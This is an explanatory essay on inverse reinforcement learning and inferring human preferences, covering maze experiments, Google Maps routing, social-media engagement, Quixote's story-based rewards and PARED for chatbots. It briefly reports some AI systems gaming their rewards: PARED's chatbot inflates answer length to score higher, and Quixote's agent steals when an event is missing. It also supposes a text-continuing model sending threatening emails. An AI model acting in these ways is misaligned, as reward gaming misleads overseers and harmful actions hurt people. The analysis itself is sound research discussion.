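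Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias by training a neural network to act as the planner, the part of a person that turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result means that this can't work without a further assumption, so Shah and colleagues tried two. In the first version, they trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind 1,000 others. In the second, without any known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the reward estimates together.

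The demonstrators were twelve programs, not people, moving around mazes of 14 by 14 squares, each with rewards on seven squares. One program planned perfectly. Five had biases: two kinds of hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, and too much or too little confidence that a move would go as intended. The other six were noisy copies of the first six. Because the researchers knew the true rewards, they could measure how much of them a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

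| What the observer assumed about the demonstrator | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Follows the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% |
| Same planner as in tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Close to perfect, details learned | 86.4% |
| Nothing, everything learned | 2.6% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. An observer that had to learn both the planner and the rewards from scratch inferred rewards that were almost useless, even with 8,000 demonstrations.

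Learning the demonstrator's bias beat both standard assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues considered the gain too small to justify the method. The learned versions use a neural network that plans only approximately. When the demonstrator was perfect, an observer with an exact planner recovered rewards worth 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 87% to 89% for the two learned versions. Shah and colleagues concluded that approximate planning reduces performance more than learning the bias improves it.

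Their full results are less favorable to the exact planner. When the perfect demonstrator's choices became noisy, the exact planner's score fell from 98.1% to 8.7%, while both learned versions stayed at about 91%. Across all twelve demonstrators, the exact planner averaged 71.9%. Exact planning works well only if the observer is also right about how random the choices are, which is one of the unknowns with real people.

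An observer who knows the bias may learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a walker stands near a hole, with a small reward on one side and a larger one on the other. A rational walker keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her steps don't show which one she wants. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

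People who are trying to teach also depart from the standard assumptions. Milli (2022), in her Berkeley doctoral thesis *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, nevertheless proved that when a person and a robot share a goal, a robot that assumes ordinary, approximately rational choice is more robust than one that assumes the person is teaching. Experiments with human data supported this result.

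### Bus engines, taxis and car taxes

Records of everyday decisions come from real settings rather than artificial towns and mazes, but nobody knows the true rewards behind those decisions. In a 1987 study, John Rust examined how Harold Zurcher decided when to replace the engines of Madison's buses. Rust scored each candidate set of costs by its likelihood given Zurcher's recorded decisions.

Suppose that a bus spent ten months at very high mileage and Zurcher replaced the engine in two of them. Costs that imply a 20% chance of replacement in each such month make this record about four times as probable as costs that imply a 5% chance. To calculate these percentages, the program has to work out the best replacement plan for every set of costs it tries. Rawat and Rust describe an outer loop that proposes costs and an inner loop that solves the whole decision problem for them.

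A high likelihood means that the model describes Zurcher's decisions well. It doesn't mean that he consciously weighed those costs, but for many economists' purposes this hardly matters, because they want to know what people would do under conditions that have never occurred. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the tax had hardly changed, past data could not show directly what a lower one would do. In 2022 Gillingham and colleagues used car owners' decisions under the existing tax to estimate their preferences, and then simulated other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The forecast can't be fully tested unless Denmark makes the change.

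More recent work has made such forecasts easier to trust in some cases. Rawat and Rust cite results from 2021 and 2026 showing that some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the data, so the economist doesn't have to know which one is true. They also cite a 2026 method that estimates these models up to a thousand times faster and can represent the rewards with a neural network.

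In a 2025 study of professional tennis, Anderson and colleagues treated the reward as known and inferred players' beliefs about where to aim, instead of inferring the reward. As with the chess beginner, the goal is clear from the rules, since a server wants to win the game. A player who serves to the wrong side too often therefore has a mistaken belief rather than a preference for losing points.

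In an early test of IRL on everyday records, Ziebart and colleagues fitted their maximum entropy method in 2008 to the journeys of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They scored it by how much its predicted routes overlapped with the ones the drivers took. Fifteen years later, researchers at Google ran the same method and several others on a far larger set of journeys.

### 110 million trips

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips on a worldwide road network with about 200 million states. They described their work as the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting, and Rawat and Rust repeated this description in August 2026. The trips came from people using Google Maps navigation over two weeks. The researchers removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length.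 They trained on trips from some dates and tested on 10 million trips from others.

The program received the start and destination of a trip and proposed one route. For the main score, the route counted as correct only if it matched the traveller's route exactly. The table gives the results for nine cities, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham. "Two-wheelers" are mopeds, scooters and similar vehicles. The simple reward adds up known features of each road. The detailed reward also includes a neural network and a separate number for every stretch of road.

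| Method | Exact matches, cars | Exact matches, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-set penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Maximum entropy, simple reward | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Maximum entropy, detailed reward | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| Google's new method, detailed reward | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Engineers had set penalties by hand for things most drivers dislike, such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Even with a simple reward, IRL did better than these penalties, which supports the argument from driving that people's choices reflect weights that are hard to write down.

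The paper's headline result is a 16% to 24% improvement in route quality. The 16% is for cars worldwide, where exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, or about 7 more trips in every 100. The 24% is for two-wheelers in the nine cities only, because Google had no worldwide data for them. For cars worldwide, the overlap between the two routes rose less, from 69% to 72%.

Barnes and colleagues at Google combined two older ways of modelling a traveller. They model her next several turns as if she considers many routes and usually picks a good one, and the rest of the trip as if she takes the best route, which is much quicker to compute. The version that switches after ten steps was the most accurate and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. They suggest that people may plan this way too, carefully nearby and roughly further off. But it was only a fraction of a percentage point more accurate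 than maximum entropy IRL, so the result is slight evidence about how people plan.

The study also gives a practical reason to learn rewards instead of copying behaviour. A policy for driving depends on the destination, so a program that copied drivers would need a different set of turns for each of millions of possible destinations. The reward for each stretch of road is the same for every trip, so Google can compute it once, store it, and use an ordinary search program to find the best route to anywhere. This is the kind of transfer that Ng and Russell had hoped for, at least between destinations on the same roads.

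It is less clear whether the learned rewards reflect anyone's preferences. Most of the improvement over the simple reward came from the extra detail, which in the worldwide model meant 360 million adjustable numbers. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the program gave that stretch a large positive reward. This corrected the routes by making up for the error in the map, so it would be misleading to read the reward as a preference for that stretch of road.

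A driver's ignorance can affect the learned rewards in the same way. If she takes the main road every morning because she doesn't know about a quiet side street, the program may learn that she prefers the main road. Barnes and colleagues tried to remove poor routes from the data, but they acknowledge that the program will still learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

The travellers were using navigation, and some took a route because the app had suggested it, which adds to the doubt. A model that learns from such trips partly learns the app's earlier advice. Another reason for doubt is that the model assigns one set of rewards to everyone in a region, which can hide disagreement among drivers, just as a chatbot's reward model can hide disagreement among raters. The researchers mention personal rewards as a possible next step.

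These worries are minor for route choice, because most people who drive to work want to get there quickly and without trouble. Christiano had named driving between two places as a task where inference works. Online, what people do can differ much more from what they want.

### Scrolling and wanting

Someone who deletes a social media app from her phone, but scrolls for an hour whenever it is there, has chosen both whether to have the app available and what to do with it. Milli studied what an observer can learn from each kind of choice, using a theory of temptation that the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in 2001.

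In their theory, each item $x$ has a value $u(x)$ that the person endorses on reflection and a pull $v(x)$ that she feels when it is in front of her. Faced with a menu $M$, she picks the item with the highest sum of the two. Beforehand, she values the menu at

$$\max_{x \in M}\big[u(x) + v(x)\big] - \max_{y \in M} v(y)$$

where the last term is the strongest pull on the menu. Suppose a salad has a value of 3 and no pull, while a cake has a value of 1 and a pull of 3. At a café that serves both, she picks the cake, because $1 + 3$ is more than $3 + 0$. That menu is worth $4 - 3 = 1$ to her in advance. A café that serves only salad is worth 3, so she would rather go there.

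An observer who saw only her meals would see her eat cake whenever it was offered. These choices reveal the sum of $u$ and $v$, and a cake with a value of 4 and no pull would produce the same choices. Milli proved that an observer who ignores temptation and models the person as rational can't recover what that person wanted beforehand. Choices between menus can reveal it, because someone who felt no temptation would have no reason to prefer the shorter menu.

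For this to work, the person has to foresee her own temptation and make many comparisons. With $n$ items, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to $n^2 \log n$ for a full answer and $n \log n$ for an approximate one. Ignoring constant factors, 100 items would require roughly 66,000 comparisons for a full answer or 660 for an approximate one. Few people would make even 660, so an observer would have to find such choices in everyday life, for example when someone blocks a website or keeps biscuits out of the house.

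Platforms usually rank posts by *engagement*, or how likely a user is to click, like, reply or share. Milli treated these actions as evidence of whether the user values the post, and tested the idea on Twitter with data from millions of users. Her method relies on a rare but clear signal: when users select "don't show me this", it assumes they don't value the post. It then uses these cases to infer what all the other actions mean.

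For example, suppose users reply to 6% of the posts they dismiss in this way and to 2% of the others. A reply is then a sign that the user does not value the post, although it would raise the post in a ranking by engagement. The method has to assume rational choice only for the dismiss button, not for every button. It still misses posts that people regret but never dismiss. Someone who regrets spending an evening in an argument may never press the button, and her replies would look like those of a satisfied user. Milli checked the results qualitatively.

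In 2025 Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for people with the posts they would have seen in chronological order, and asked the users what they wanted to see. The ranking favoured emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side. It was good at finding posts that people react to, but users said they did not prefer the political posts it chose.

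People's clicks and survey answers conflict, and it isn't clear which show their real preference. A survey answer is also a choice, and it takes little effort to say that one would like calmer politics. But a machine that learned from clicks alone would ignore what the same people say. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan have modelled such users as having two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one reflective. In their model, a long session may mean that the user is enjoying what she sees or that she is unable to stop.

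### Good predictions from a worthless reward function

The simple Boltzmann model does well where people make few systematic mistakes, which mostly explains why it matched the judgements that Jern and colleagues collected almost perfectly, while Evans and colleagues found it inadequate. Nobody in the first study was tempted by a doughnut shop on their route or walked to a noodle shop without knowing it had closed, so there were no systematic errors to explain. Google's results fit the same pattern, since a commuter at a junction feels little temptation. An observer needs little psychology in such situations, but has to know in advance that a situation is of this kind.

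Researchers also disagree, more fundamentally, about how to tell whether a method works. Rust's and Google's scores measure how well a model accounts for what people do. Shah and colleagues measured this too, by rearranging the walls of the maze and testing how often each observer could predict the demonstrator's moves. Because they also knew the true rewards, their results show whether the observers that predicted better also inferred the demonstrator's rewards more accurately. The table gives results for three of their observers watching the perfect demonstrator.

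| How the observer modelled the demonstrator | Moves predicted in new mazes | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Learned planner that began as perfect | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned planner that began from nothing | 72.4% | 2.6% |

Ranking the observers by prediction reverses their ranking by reward. This is partly because several moves are often equally good in these mazes, so an observer can have the right goal and still guess the wrong step. That does not explain the result in the last row, where the observer predicted the most moves because its planner and its rewards had adapted to each other. Together they reproduced the behaviour, but the rewards were almost useless to a planner that simply maximised them.

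Google's program avoids the worst of this because the researchers assumed a sensible planner and started from the fastest route with hand-set penalties. They based those assumptions on what drivers are generally trying to do. They could not have derived them from the prediction score, because the observer in the last row would have scored best.

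## Learning from books, films and the web

Google's researchers knew roughly what drivers want, so they could build that knowledge into their program. For most other activities, Russell hoped machines could get such knowledge from books, films and the web. In his 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, he called this material "an incredible resource" because it covers what people do and what others think of it, including "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why".

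People's attitudes toward actions matter as much as the actions. A machine could learn from a record of a burglary that the burglar wanted the silver, but if it learned from actions alone, it would treat his preferences like anyone else's. It could learn from a record of his trial that other people object. Reactions can also help to identify mistakes. The woman who silences her alarm every morning may complain about it at lunch, which suggests that she isn't simply choosing sleep. An action usually has many features, and the reasons people give help to identify which of them provoked the reaction.

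Reactions are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result still applies. Learning preferences from reactions requires assuming that people mostly reward what they approve of and punish what they disapprove of. This is plausible, although courts have jailed people whom later generations admired.

### One theft at three levels

In an invented scene, Daniel takes $60 from the till at the garage where he works and buys insulin for his daughter. His workmate Ruth sees him and quietly puts $60 of her own into the till. The owner finds out and fires Daniel, and the other mechanics stop speaking to the owner.

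Daniel's choice suggests that he cares more about his daughter's health than about his job or the owner's money. In one respect a story is better evidence than a recording, because the narrator can state what Daniel believed and what else he had tried, such as asking for an advance on his wages. Steinhardt and Evans warned that observers often misread these things. But Daniel doesn't exist, so his choice is evidence of how the author thinks a desperate father would act. The author may be wrong, or may have needed a theft for the plot. If the scene came from a newspaper, the choice would be real, but the reporter would probably have only Daniel's account of what he was thinking.

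Ruth evidently thinks that the owner should get the money back, but that Daniel doesn't deserve to lose his job. The owner disagrees about the job, and the mechanics side with Ruth. Suppose that in another version Daniel spends the money on a watch, and Ruth reports him. The theft is the same, so the change in her reaction shows how much his motive matters to her. A machine that observed only the theft could not learn this.

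The author's decision to tell the story is harder to interpret. She may have found the theft unusual, or she may think such thefts are far too common. *The Function of Stories* discusses six proposed functions of stories besides entertainment, including exercising empathy, forming identities and passing on unspoken social knowledge. An author who wants to exercise her readers' empathy may describe Daniel kindly because she expects them to condemn him. Her kindness is then evidence of her own attitude and of her belief that her readers held the opposite one.

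### Which events become stories

People rarely write about uneventful trips to the pharmacy. Suppose that one visit in 10,000 involves a theft, and that writers turn one theft in 1,000 into a story but only one ordinary visit in 100 million. Then 100 million visits would include 10,000 thefts, which would produce ten stories, and the ordinary visits would produce about one. A machine that treated these eleven stories as a fair sample would estimate that about 91% of pharmacy visits involve a theft.

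The machine could correct for this if it knew how likely each kind of event was to become a story:

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{told}) \propto P(\text{told} \mid \text{event})\, P(\text{event})$$

The stories don't reveal those probabilities, but other records might, such as the pharmacy's sales. The bias also affects which kinds of behaviour stories cover. Ian Horswill, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, observes that popular stories are generally about things like attachment, violence and conflict, and often focus on how these social processes break down.

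Villains cause a different problem. IRL works best on people who pursue their goals competently, as the thieves in a heist film do. An observer could infer the thieves' reward function more accurately than that of an honest but confused guard, and would then need some other reason not to serve the thieves. The reactions of other characters often provide one, but not in a film that invites the audience to cheer when the thieves escape.

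Authors are not a representative sample of humanity either. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, said in WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values* that a culture's stories "implicitly encode the values of the writers". People who never wrote anything appear in the record only as others described them, and a culture with few published books may appear mainly in visitors' accounts. Designers could give less common perspectives more weight, but they can't determine from the texts alone how much weight is fair.

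### Turning stories into rewards

*Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016) describes Quixote, a program Riedl built with his colleague Brent Harrison that turns stories into a reward function. Quixote starts with many short accounts of the same activity, written by different people. Because people skip different steps and use different words, it first cleans up the accounts with a method from *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs*, which groups sentences with similar meanings into events and discards sentences that fit no group. The method then compares the events in pairs to find which must come before others and which never occur in the same story. This produces a *plot graph*, a compact map of all the ways the activity can go. Quixote lays out these sequences of events as a tree that branches wherever one story departs from another.

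In the first test, a virtual agent had to fetch medicine from a pharmacy. A program whose only goal was to get the medicine would tend to steal it, because that takes the fewest steps. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, made the plot graph for this test by hand instead of collecting stories from the public. The graph generated 213 stories, which formed a tree with 827 nodes. Each time the agent reached a new event in the tree, it earned 10 points multiplied by the share of stories containing that event, so an event in 60% of the stories earned 6. It lost 1 point for every other action. The agent also kept track of its place in the tree. Otherwise, it could have gone in and out of the bank forever to collect points, much as the bicycle program rode in circles.

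After 200,000 practice runs, the agent went to a clinic for a prescription, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong medicine and took it home. Each medical examination had a 25% chance of failing. If the first one failed, the agent tried a doctor's office after visiting the bank, and if that failed too, it bought a weaker medicine.

Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, then showed replays to 83 people and asked which of two agents acted more like a human, but not which acted better. Participants chose Quixote's agent in 74 of 108 comparisons with an agent that got rewards only for bringing medicine home, and chose the other agent in 20. When Quixote's agent was compared with one modelled on human players, they chose the agent modelled on humans 42 times and Quixote's 14 times, with 35 ties. The human players had finished getting a prescription before they went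 to the bank, while Quixote's agent mixed the two errands to save time.

The most revealing test removed single events from the tree, to imitate a program that fails to recognise part of a story. The agent still behaved acceptably in most cases, but it stole when the missing event was withdrawing money or buying either medicine. Buying takes two steps, asking and paying, while stealing only requires picking the item up. If every step loses a point and buying no longer earns anything, stealing loses fewer points. The agent had learned nothing against theft, because the stories had only made the honest route score higher and none of them showed a thief being punished. One unrecognised event is hardly an extreme circumstance, so the result casts doubt on a HuffPost essay's claim that AI trained on stories "cannot behave psychotically, except under the most extreme circumstances".

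In a later test, Quixote did learn from the public's stories, this time about a bank robbery. *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) used 60 stories from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The writers had to use simple sentences about John the robber and Sally the bank teller. After cleaning, the stories yielded about 350,000 plots, mostly the same events in different orders. Quixote then had to match the events to 97 actions available in the simulated bank.

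When the researchers made the matches by hand, the characters acted out a robbery that followed one of the plots. Automatic matching by word similarity was less reliable. At the strictest setting, Quixote found no match for what the police did, so the robbery went ahead without them. At the loosest setting, John earned points for many different events by showing Sally his gun.

News coverage made Quixote sound more like a moral education than it was. According to Innovation Toronto's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, the program learns that it will earn rewards for acting like a story's protagonist and not like the antagonist. But the main character in these stories is the robber. The reward function also covers John, Sally and the police together, so it describes how people expect a robbery to go, not what any of the characters wants. Harrison and Riedl explicitly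 distinguished this from IRL. They wanted a reward that keeps the agent's behaviour within the range of the stories, not one that explains every example. That is useful for errands where normal behaviour is good enough, but it means the agent earns points for "The police caught John" just as it does for "John showed Sally his gun", because both move the plot forward.

### What people leave behind

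People seldom mention preferences they take for granted. Someone describing a trip to the pharmacy, for example, wouldn't add that they avoided breaking its windows. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, proposed a way to learn such preferences from the state in which people leave their surroundings.

In one example, Alice asks a robot to go to a door, and the shortest path runs through a vase. Nobody told the robot to avoid the vase, but it can reason that if Alice didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now. The robot can learn much less from dust on the vase, since dust settles whether or not she wants it there. The robot can also infer goals worth pursuing. If it sees a basket of apples beside an apple tree, somebody must have made the effort to pick them, so Alice probably wants apples.

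Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, builds on maximum causal entropy IRL. The observer has no demonstration, only the present state $s_0$, so it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led there:

$$P(s_0 \mid R) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} P(\text{history} \mid R)$$

The method then looks for the reward function that makes the present state most probable. Suppose a robot starts with a 50% probability that Alice cares about a vase. If she cares, she never breaks it, but if she doesn't, she has a 20% chance of breaking it on any day. An indifferent Alice would leave the vase intact after ten days only 11% of the time, so finding it intact raises the probability that she cares to 90%. If the vase stood in a corner where she had only a 1% daily chance of breaking it, the probability would rise to just 53%, because the vase would probably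 have survived even if she didn't care. Shah and Krasheninnikov found this limitation in their own tests, which used small grids.

An older idea is to have the robot change as little as possible. Shah and Krasheninnikov object that a robot under this rule might buy coffee instead of making it, to avoid affecting the water and the coffee maker. Learning which changes people care about is more precise, but the robot must know how the world works well enough to reconstruct the past. What it infers can also conflict with its instructions. If Alice asks for a clean room, the mess she has lived with for months suggests that she doesn't care about cleanliness. Shah and Krasheninnikov added the inferred reward to the instructed one, with a weight to balance them, and said that ideally the robot would ask her. People also put up with things they can't change. A tenant may hate the wallpaper she has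 lived with for ten years, but to work that out, the robot would need to know that her lease keeps her from replacing it.

### What language models changed

Large language models learn from far more text than Quixote did, and they don't need a plot graph. Developers train them to predict each word of a text from the words before it. A model continuing the sentence "Ruth saw Daniel take the money, and" will predict better if it has learned how workmates react to a theft. Learning about attitudes as well as actions therefore improves prediction, and such models can now state the moral of a folk tale or a news story much as human readers do.

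This training produces probabilities for words, not a reward function, and what is probable in a text can be very different from what people approve of. In the pharmacy example, ten of the eleven stories involved a theft, so a model trained on them would usually continue a new pharmacy story with a theft. A user can ask the model whether stealing is wrong and get a sensible answer, but that answer is also a continuation of a text, and the model may not act on the same judgement when it continues a different text.

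Russell's household robot was supposed to learn that its owner wants coffee without making coffee-drinking its own goal. Imitating human text blurs this distinction. To continue the diary of a man who wants revenge, a model has to write what a vengeful man would write. If it can also send emails, the most natural continuation may be a threatening email, which would do the same harm whether or not revenge was the model's goal. IRL keeps an estimate of what someone wants separate from the machine's own objective, so the machine can infer that the diarist wants revenge without helping him get it. Training a model only to predict text provides no such separation. Developers add further training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, to favour some continuations over others.

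Language models also fit only part of the plan in Russell's Edge essay, in which machines explore human literature because they are uncertain about what people want. Language models are trained on human writing, but this training makes them uncertain about the next word rather than about people's preferences. Learning to predict words does not in itself make them cautious when the stakes are high.

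### Inferring rewards from written answers

Some researchers now use IRL on language models so that engineers can see what goals a model is learning. The usual way to teach a chatbot from good answers is *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains it to reproduce them word by word. This imitation produces no explicit account of what made the answers good.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, presented a method called PARED in July 2026 that does produce such an account. It describes each answer by eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, the answer's length and five measures of its topics. Another language model supplies the first two scores. PARED then fits a simple statistical classifier, $D$, that estimates from these numbers, their squares and their products how likely an answer is to be an expert's and not the chatbot's own.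 The reward for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$R(x, y) = \log D\big(\phi(x, y)\big)$$

where $\phi$ lists the eight numbers. An answer that the classifier gives an 80% chance of being an expert's gets $-0.22$, and one with a 20% chance gets $-1.61$. Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to raise this reward without moving too far from where it started. As its answers improve, PARED refits the classifier to the new ones.

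The main experiment used 4,000 example answers, half for adults and half for children, with a separate reward for each audience. The chatbot was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. A different language model compared the trained chatbot's answers with the original model's on 800 held-out questions. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers left out pairs where the two judgements differed. The table shows how often the trained chatbot's answers won. "Direct reward" means training on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without using the examples. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot to raise the probability of the expert's answers relative to its own.

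| Method | Starting from the original model | Starting after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 79.0% | – |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Direct reward | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED did best as a second stage after fine-tuning, so the examples contained something useful that imitation had missed. Its lead over DPO is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. With only 500 examples, PARED won 64.6% of comparisons when training started from the original model and 65.5% after fine-tuning, compared with 57.9% for fine-tuning alone. On a second chatbot, Gemma 3-4B, PARED after fine-tuning won 61.8%, up from 50.1% for fine-tuning alone. But the direct reward won 75.9%, so the inferred reward was a worse guide there than the two scores that went into it.

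The explicit reward made one failure easy to diagnose. The classifier gave length a positive weight, so a longer answer could earn a higher reward without being better. When Wiliński and colleagues kept the classifier fixed during training, the fine-tuned chatbot's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens, or word fragments, to 1,480, while the experts' averaged 532. By the end, the classifier rated the chatbot's answer as more expert-like than an expert's about 92% of the time, but the chatbot won only 58.1% of comparisons. Refitting the classifier during training kept the average near 648 tokens. Leaving length out of the reward worked almost as well, with a win rate of 83.7% for a fixed classifier and 84.6% for a refitted one.

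The reward measures how the experts differ from this particular chatbot, which isn't the same as what the experts care about. If both are equally polite, politeness can't help the classifier tell them apart, so it earns no reward, however much it matters to the experts. The chatbot could then become ruder without losing reward until the next refit, and even then it would lose reward only if the eight numbers captured rudeness.

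Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, rather than human experts, wrote the example answers in the main experiment. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge this and also note that using a single language model as judge may have biased the results toward that model's stylistic preferences. The results are good evidence that IRL can extract a usable reward from written answers, but little evidence that it can learn what people want from what they write.

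Wiliński and colleagues describe two related methods. In 2024, Joselowitz and colleagues took models already trained on human feedback and inferred the rewards behind that training. In 2026, Damani and colleagues combined a classifier like PARED's with tasks whose answers a program can check, so that a chatbot would learn to get the answers right while keeping the style of the human demonstrations.

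PARED learns by comparing experts' answers with one model's, so its reward is tied to that model. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes separating the reward from the chatbot by learning a score directly from expert data. The score would measure how closely any behaviour resembles the experts', and engineers could inspect it, correct it and reuse it with other systems. Automated attackers would look for behaviour that wrongly scores well, and human experts would approve each repair. The paper lists unlabelled documents and video as possible sources of data. For robots, it suggests using video to learn natural movement, which is very different from learning judgments such as who deserves a medal.

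Their paper proposes a system but does not test it in full. They point out that without examples of bad behaviour, the score marks such behaviour as bad only implicitly, because it is unlike the good examples. Quixote's agent also learned without bad examples. Adding them would help, but somebody has to label them, since a collection of films shows both good and bad behaviour.

### Can a machine learn kindness from examples?

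Melanie Mitchell, who had criticised Russell's book, doubted that IRL could teach machines ethics. In a December 2022 column, which the Santa Fe Institute quotes, she wrote that notions such as kindness are "much more complex and context-dependent than anything IRL has mastered so far". She thought machines would first have to grasp humanlike concepts of any kind. The simulated bank robbery illustrates her point, because at the loosest setting Quixote had to find some action to match "John sees Sally", although the simulation contained nothing that reasonably corresponded to seeing.

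One reply to Mitchell is that IRL doesn't have to supply the concepts. In PARED, a language model judges whether an answer is harmless, and IRL only works out how much harmlessness should count for each audience. This approach was hardly possible for Quixote in 2016. The reply works only if the language model's judgement is sound, and PARED's main evidence for that comes from another language model.

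Another reply is that people learn about kindness from examples too, and books describe it in far more situations than any laboratory could stage. This variety helps with context only if the machine learns which details of a situation matter. Researchers could test this with pairs of scenes like Daniel's that differ in one respect, such as whether he buys insulin or a watch, or whether the owner is rich or nearly bankrupt. If the machine's judgment of Ruth changed in exactly the cases where people's judgments change, that would be evidence against Mitchell's view. Agreement on the original scene alone would not be evidence against it, because a machine could reach the same judgment by having read many stories in which a friend covers for a thief.

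## Whether preferences inferred from behaviour are what a machine should serve

Even if a machine knew a person's reward function exactly, acting on it might still be wrong. The person may want something that is bad for her, want something only because somebody manipulated her, or want her neighbour to suffer.

### The case for serving preferences

Russell's first principle is that a machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. In Carroll's podcast interview *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, he stressed that these preferences are about how the whole future unfolds. Someone may prefer one future to another because fewer strangers go hungry in it, because a court treats both sides fairly, or because her father keeps his dignity in hospital. A machine that serves her preferences therefore isn't necessarily serving selfish ends.

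How a result comes about can matter too. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) imagines a woman called Harriet who wants to climb Everest. A robot that carried her to the summit would have misunderstood her, because she wants to meet the challenge herself. A better robot would check her equipment, stay within reach and accept that she is risking her life.

If machines don't defer to people's preferences, somebody else has to decide what is good for those people. Russell follows the economist John Harsanyi, who held that in judging what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". An engineer who substituted a list of worthy goals would impose her own values on millions of strangers. Russell also answers the objection that no single set of values is correct because cultures disagree. He says the robot only has to predict people's preferences,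 not adopt them. A robot in a vegetarian household doesn't cook meat there, but it will cook meat for the neighbours if they borrow it for a dinner party.

Deferring in this way would be a lot to ask of a person. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* points out that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives, while a robot has no interests of its own to give up.

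### Choices made from duty

Economists have often treated revealed preference as a theory of welfare, inferring that if someone chooses coffee over tea, coffee makes her better off. Amartya Sen disputed this inference in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and *Rational Fools* (1977). He argued that people also follow rules and sometimes act from *commitment*, doing what they think is right even though it leaves them worse off.

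In one of Sen's examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which he would have taken. The first says the smaller one, so the second replies that he has nothing to complain about. But the first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, not because he wanted it. A robot that inferred his preferences from years of polite choices might always give him the small apple.

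Rules can mislead an observer in the same way. Suppose that cleaning a shared kitchen takes effort worth 3 and benefits each of two flatmates by 2. Neither would clean for her own sake, since she would lose 1. If both follow a rule of cleaning once a week, each gains $2 + 2 - 3 = 1$. A robot that observes them and assumes that each cleans for her own benefit will conclude that her cleaning is worth at least 3 to her. If one flatmate moves out, the robot will advise the other to keep cleaning at a loss.

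Russell can reply that preferences, in his broad sense, include commitments. The first boy prefers a future in which both boys are polite, and the flatmates prefer one in which people do their share. Sen's examples then fit the theory, but a person's reward function no longer measures how well her life is going.

The difference matters when a machine serves two people. Russell divides a person's preferences into her own well-being, $w$, and her concern for others. If $C_{AB}$ is how much Alice cares about Bob, and $C_{BA}$ how much he cares about her, then

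$$U_A = w_A + C_{AB}\,w_B, \qquad U_B = w_B + C_{BA}\,w_A$$

and the sum that the machine maximises is

$$U_A + U_B = (1 + C_{BA})\,w_A + (1 + C_{AB})\,w_B$$

Suppose Alice is selfish, so $C_{AB} = 0$, while Bob cares half as much about her well-being as about his own. Her well-being then counts for 1.5 and his for 1. If each person's well-being grows with the logarithm of their money, the machine will give Alice £60 out of every £100 and Bob £40, because his concern for her adds to the weight her well-being gets.

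Russell accepts this result. In his model Bob would be at peace with it, and it seems less strange if Alice is Bob's newborn daughter. This is a good defence if Bob acts from affection. If he gave way to Alice out of fairness, he may resent the result, as the boy with the small apple did. Russell says that resentment would require a different model, but Bob's past generosity may look the same whether he acted from affection or fairness.

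### Preferences that change

People may learn to want less because they have never had much. The philosopher Jon Elster called such preferences *adaptive* and compared them to those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. For example, a woman whose family never let her study may sincerely say that she doesn't want to, and a machine that served her preferences would never suggest a class.

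One answer is that she doesn't yet know what she would prefer. Russell told Carroll that he had never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others can't bear to smell, so he didn't know how he would rank a future full of it. A school leaver choosing between librarianship and coal mining is in much the same position. A machine that allowed for this uncertainty might offer the woman a trial lesson. But a lesson can change her tastes as well as reveal them, so it isn't a neutral test of what she wanted beforehand.

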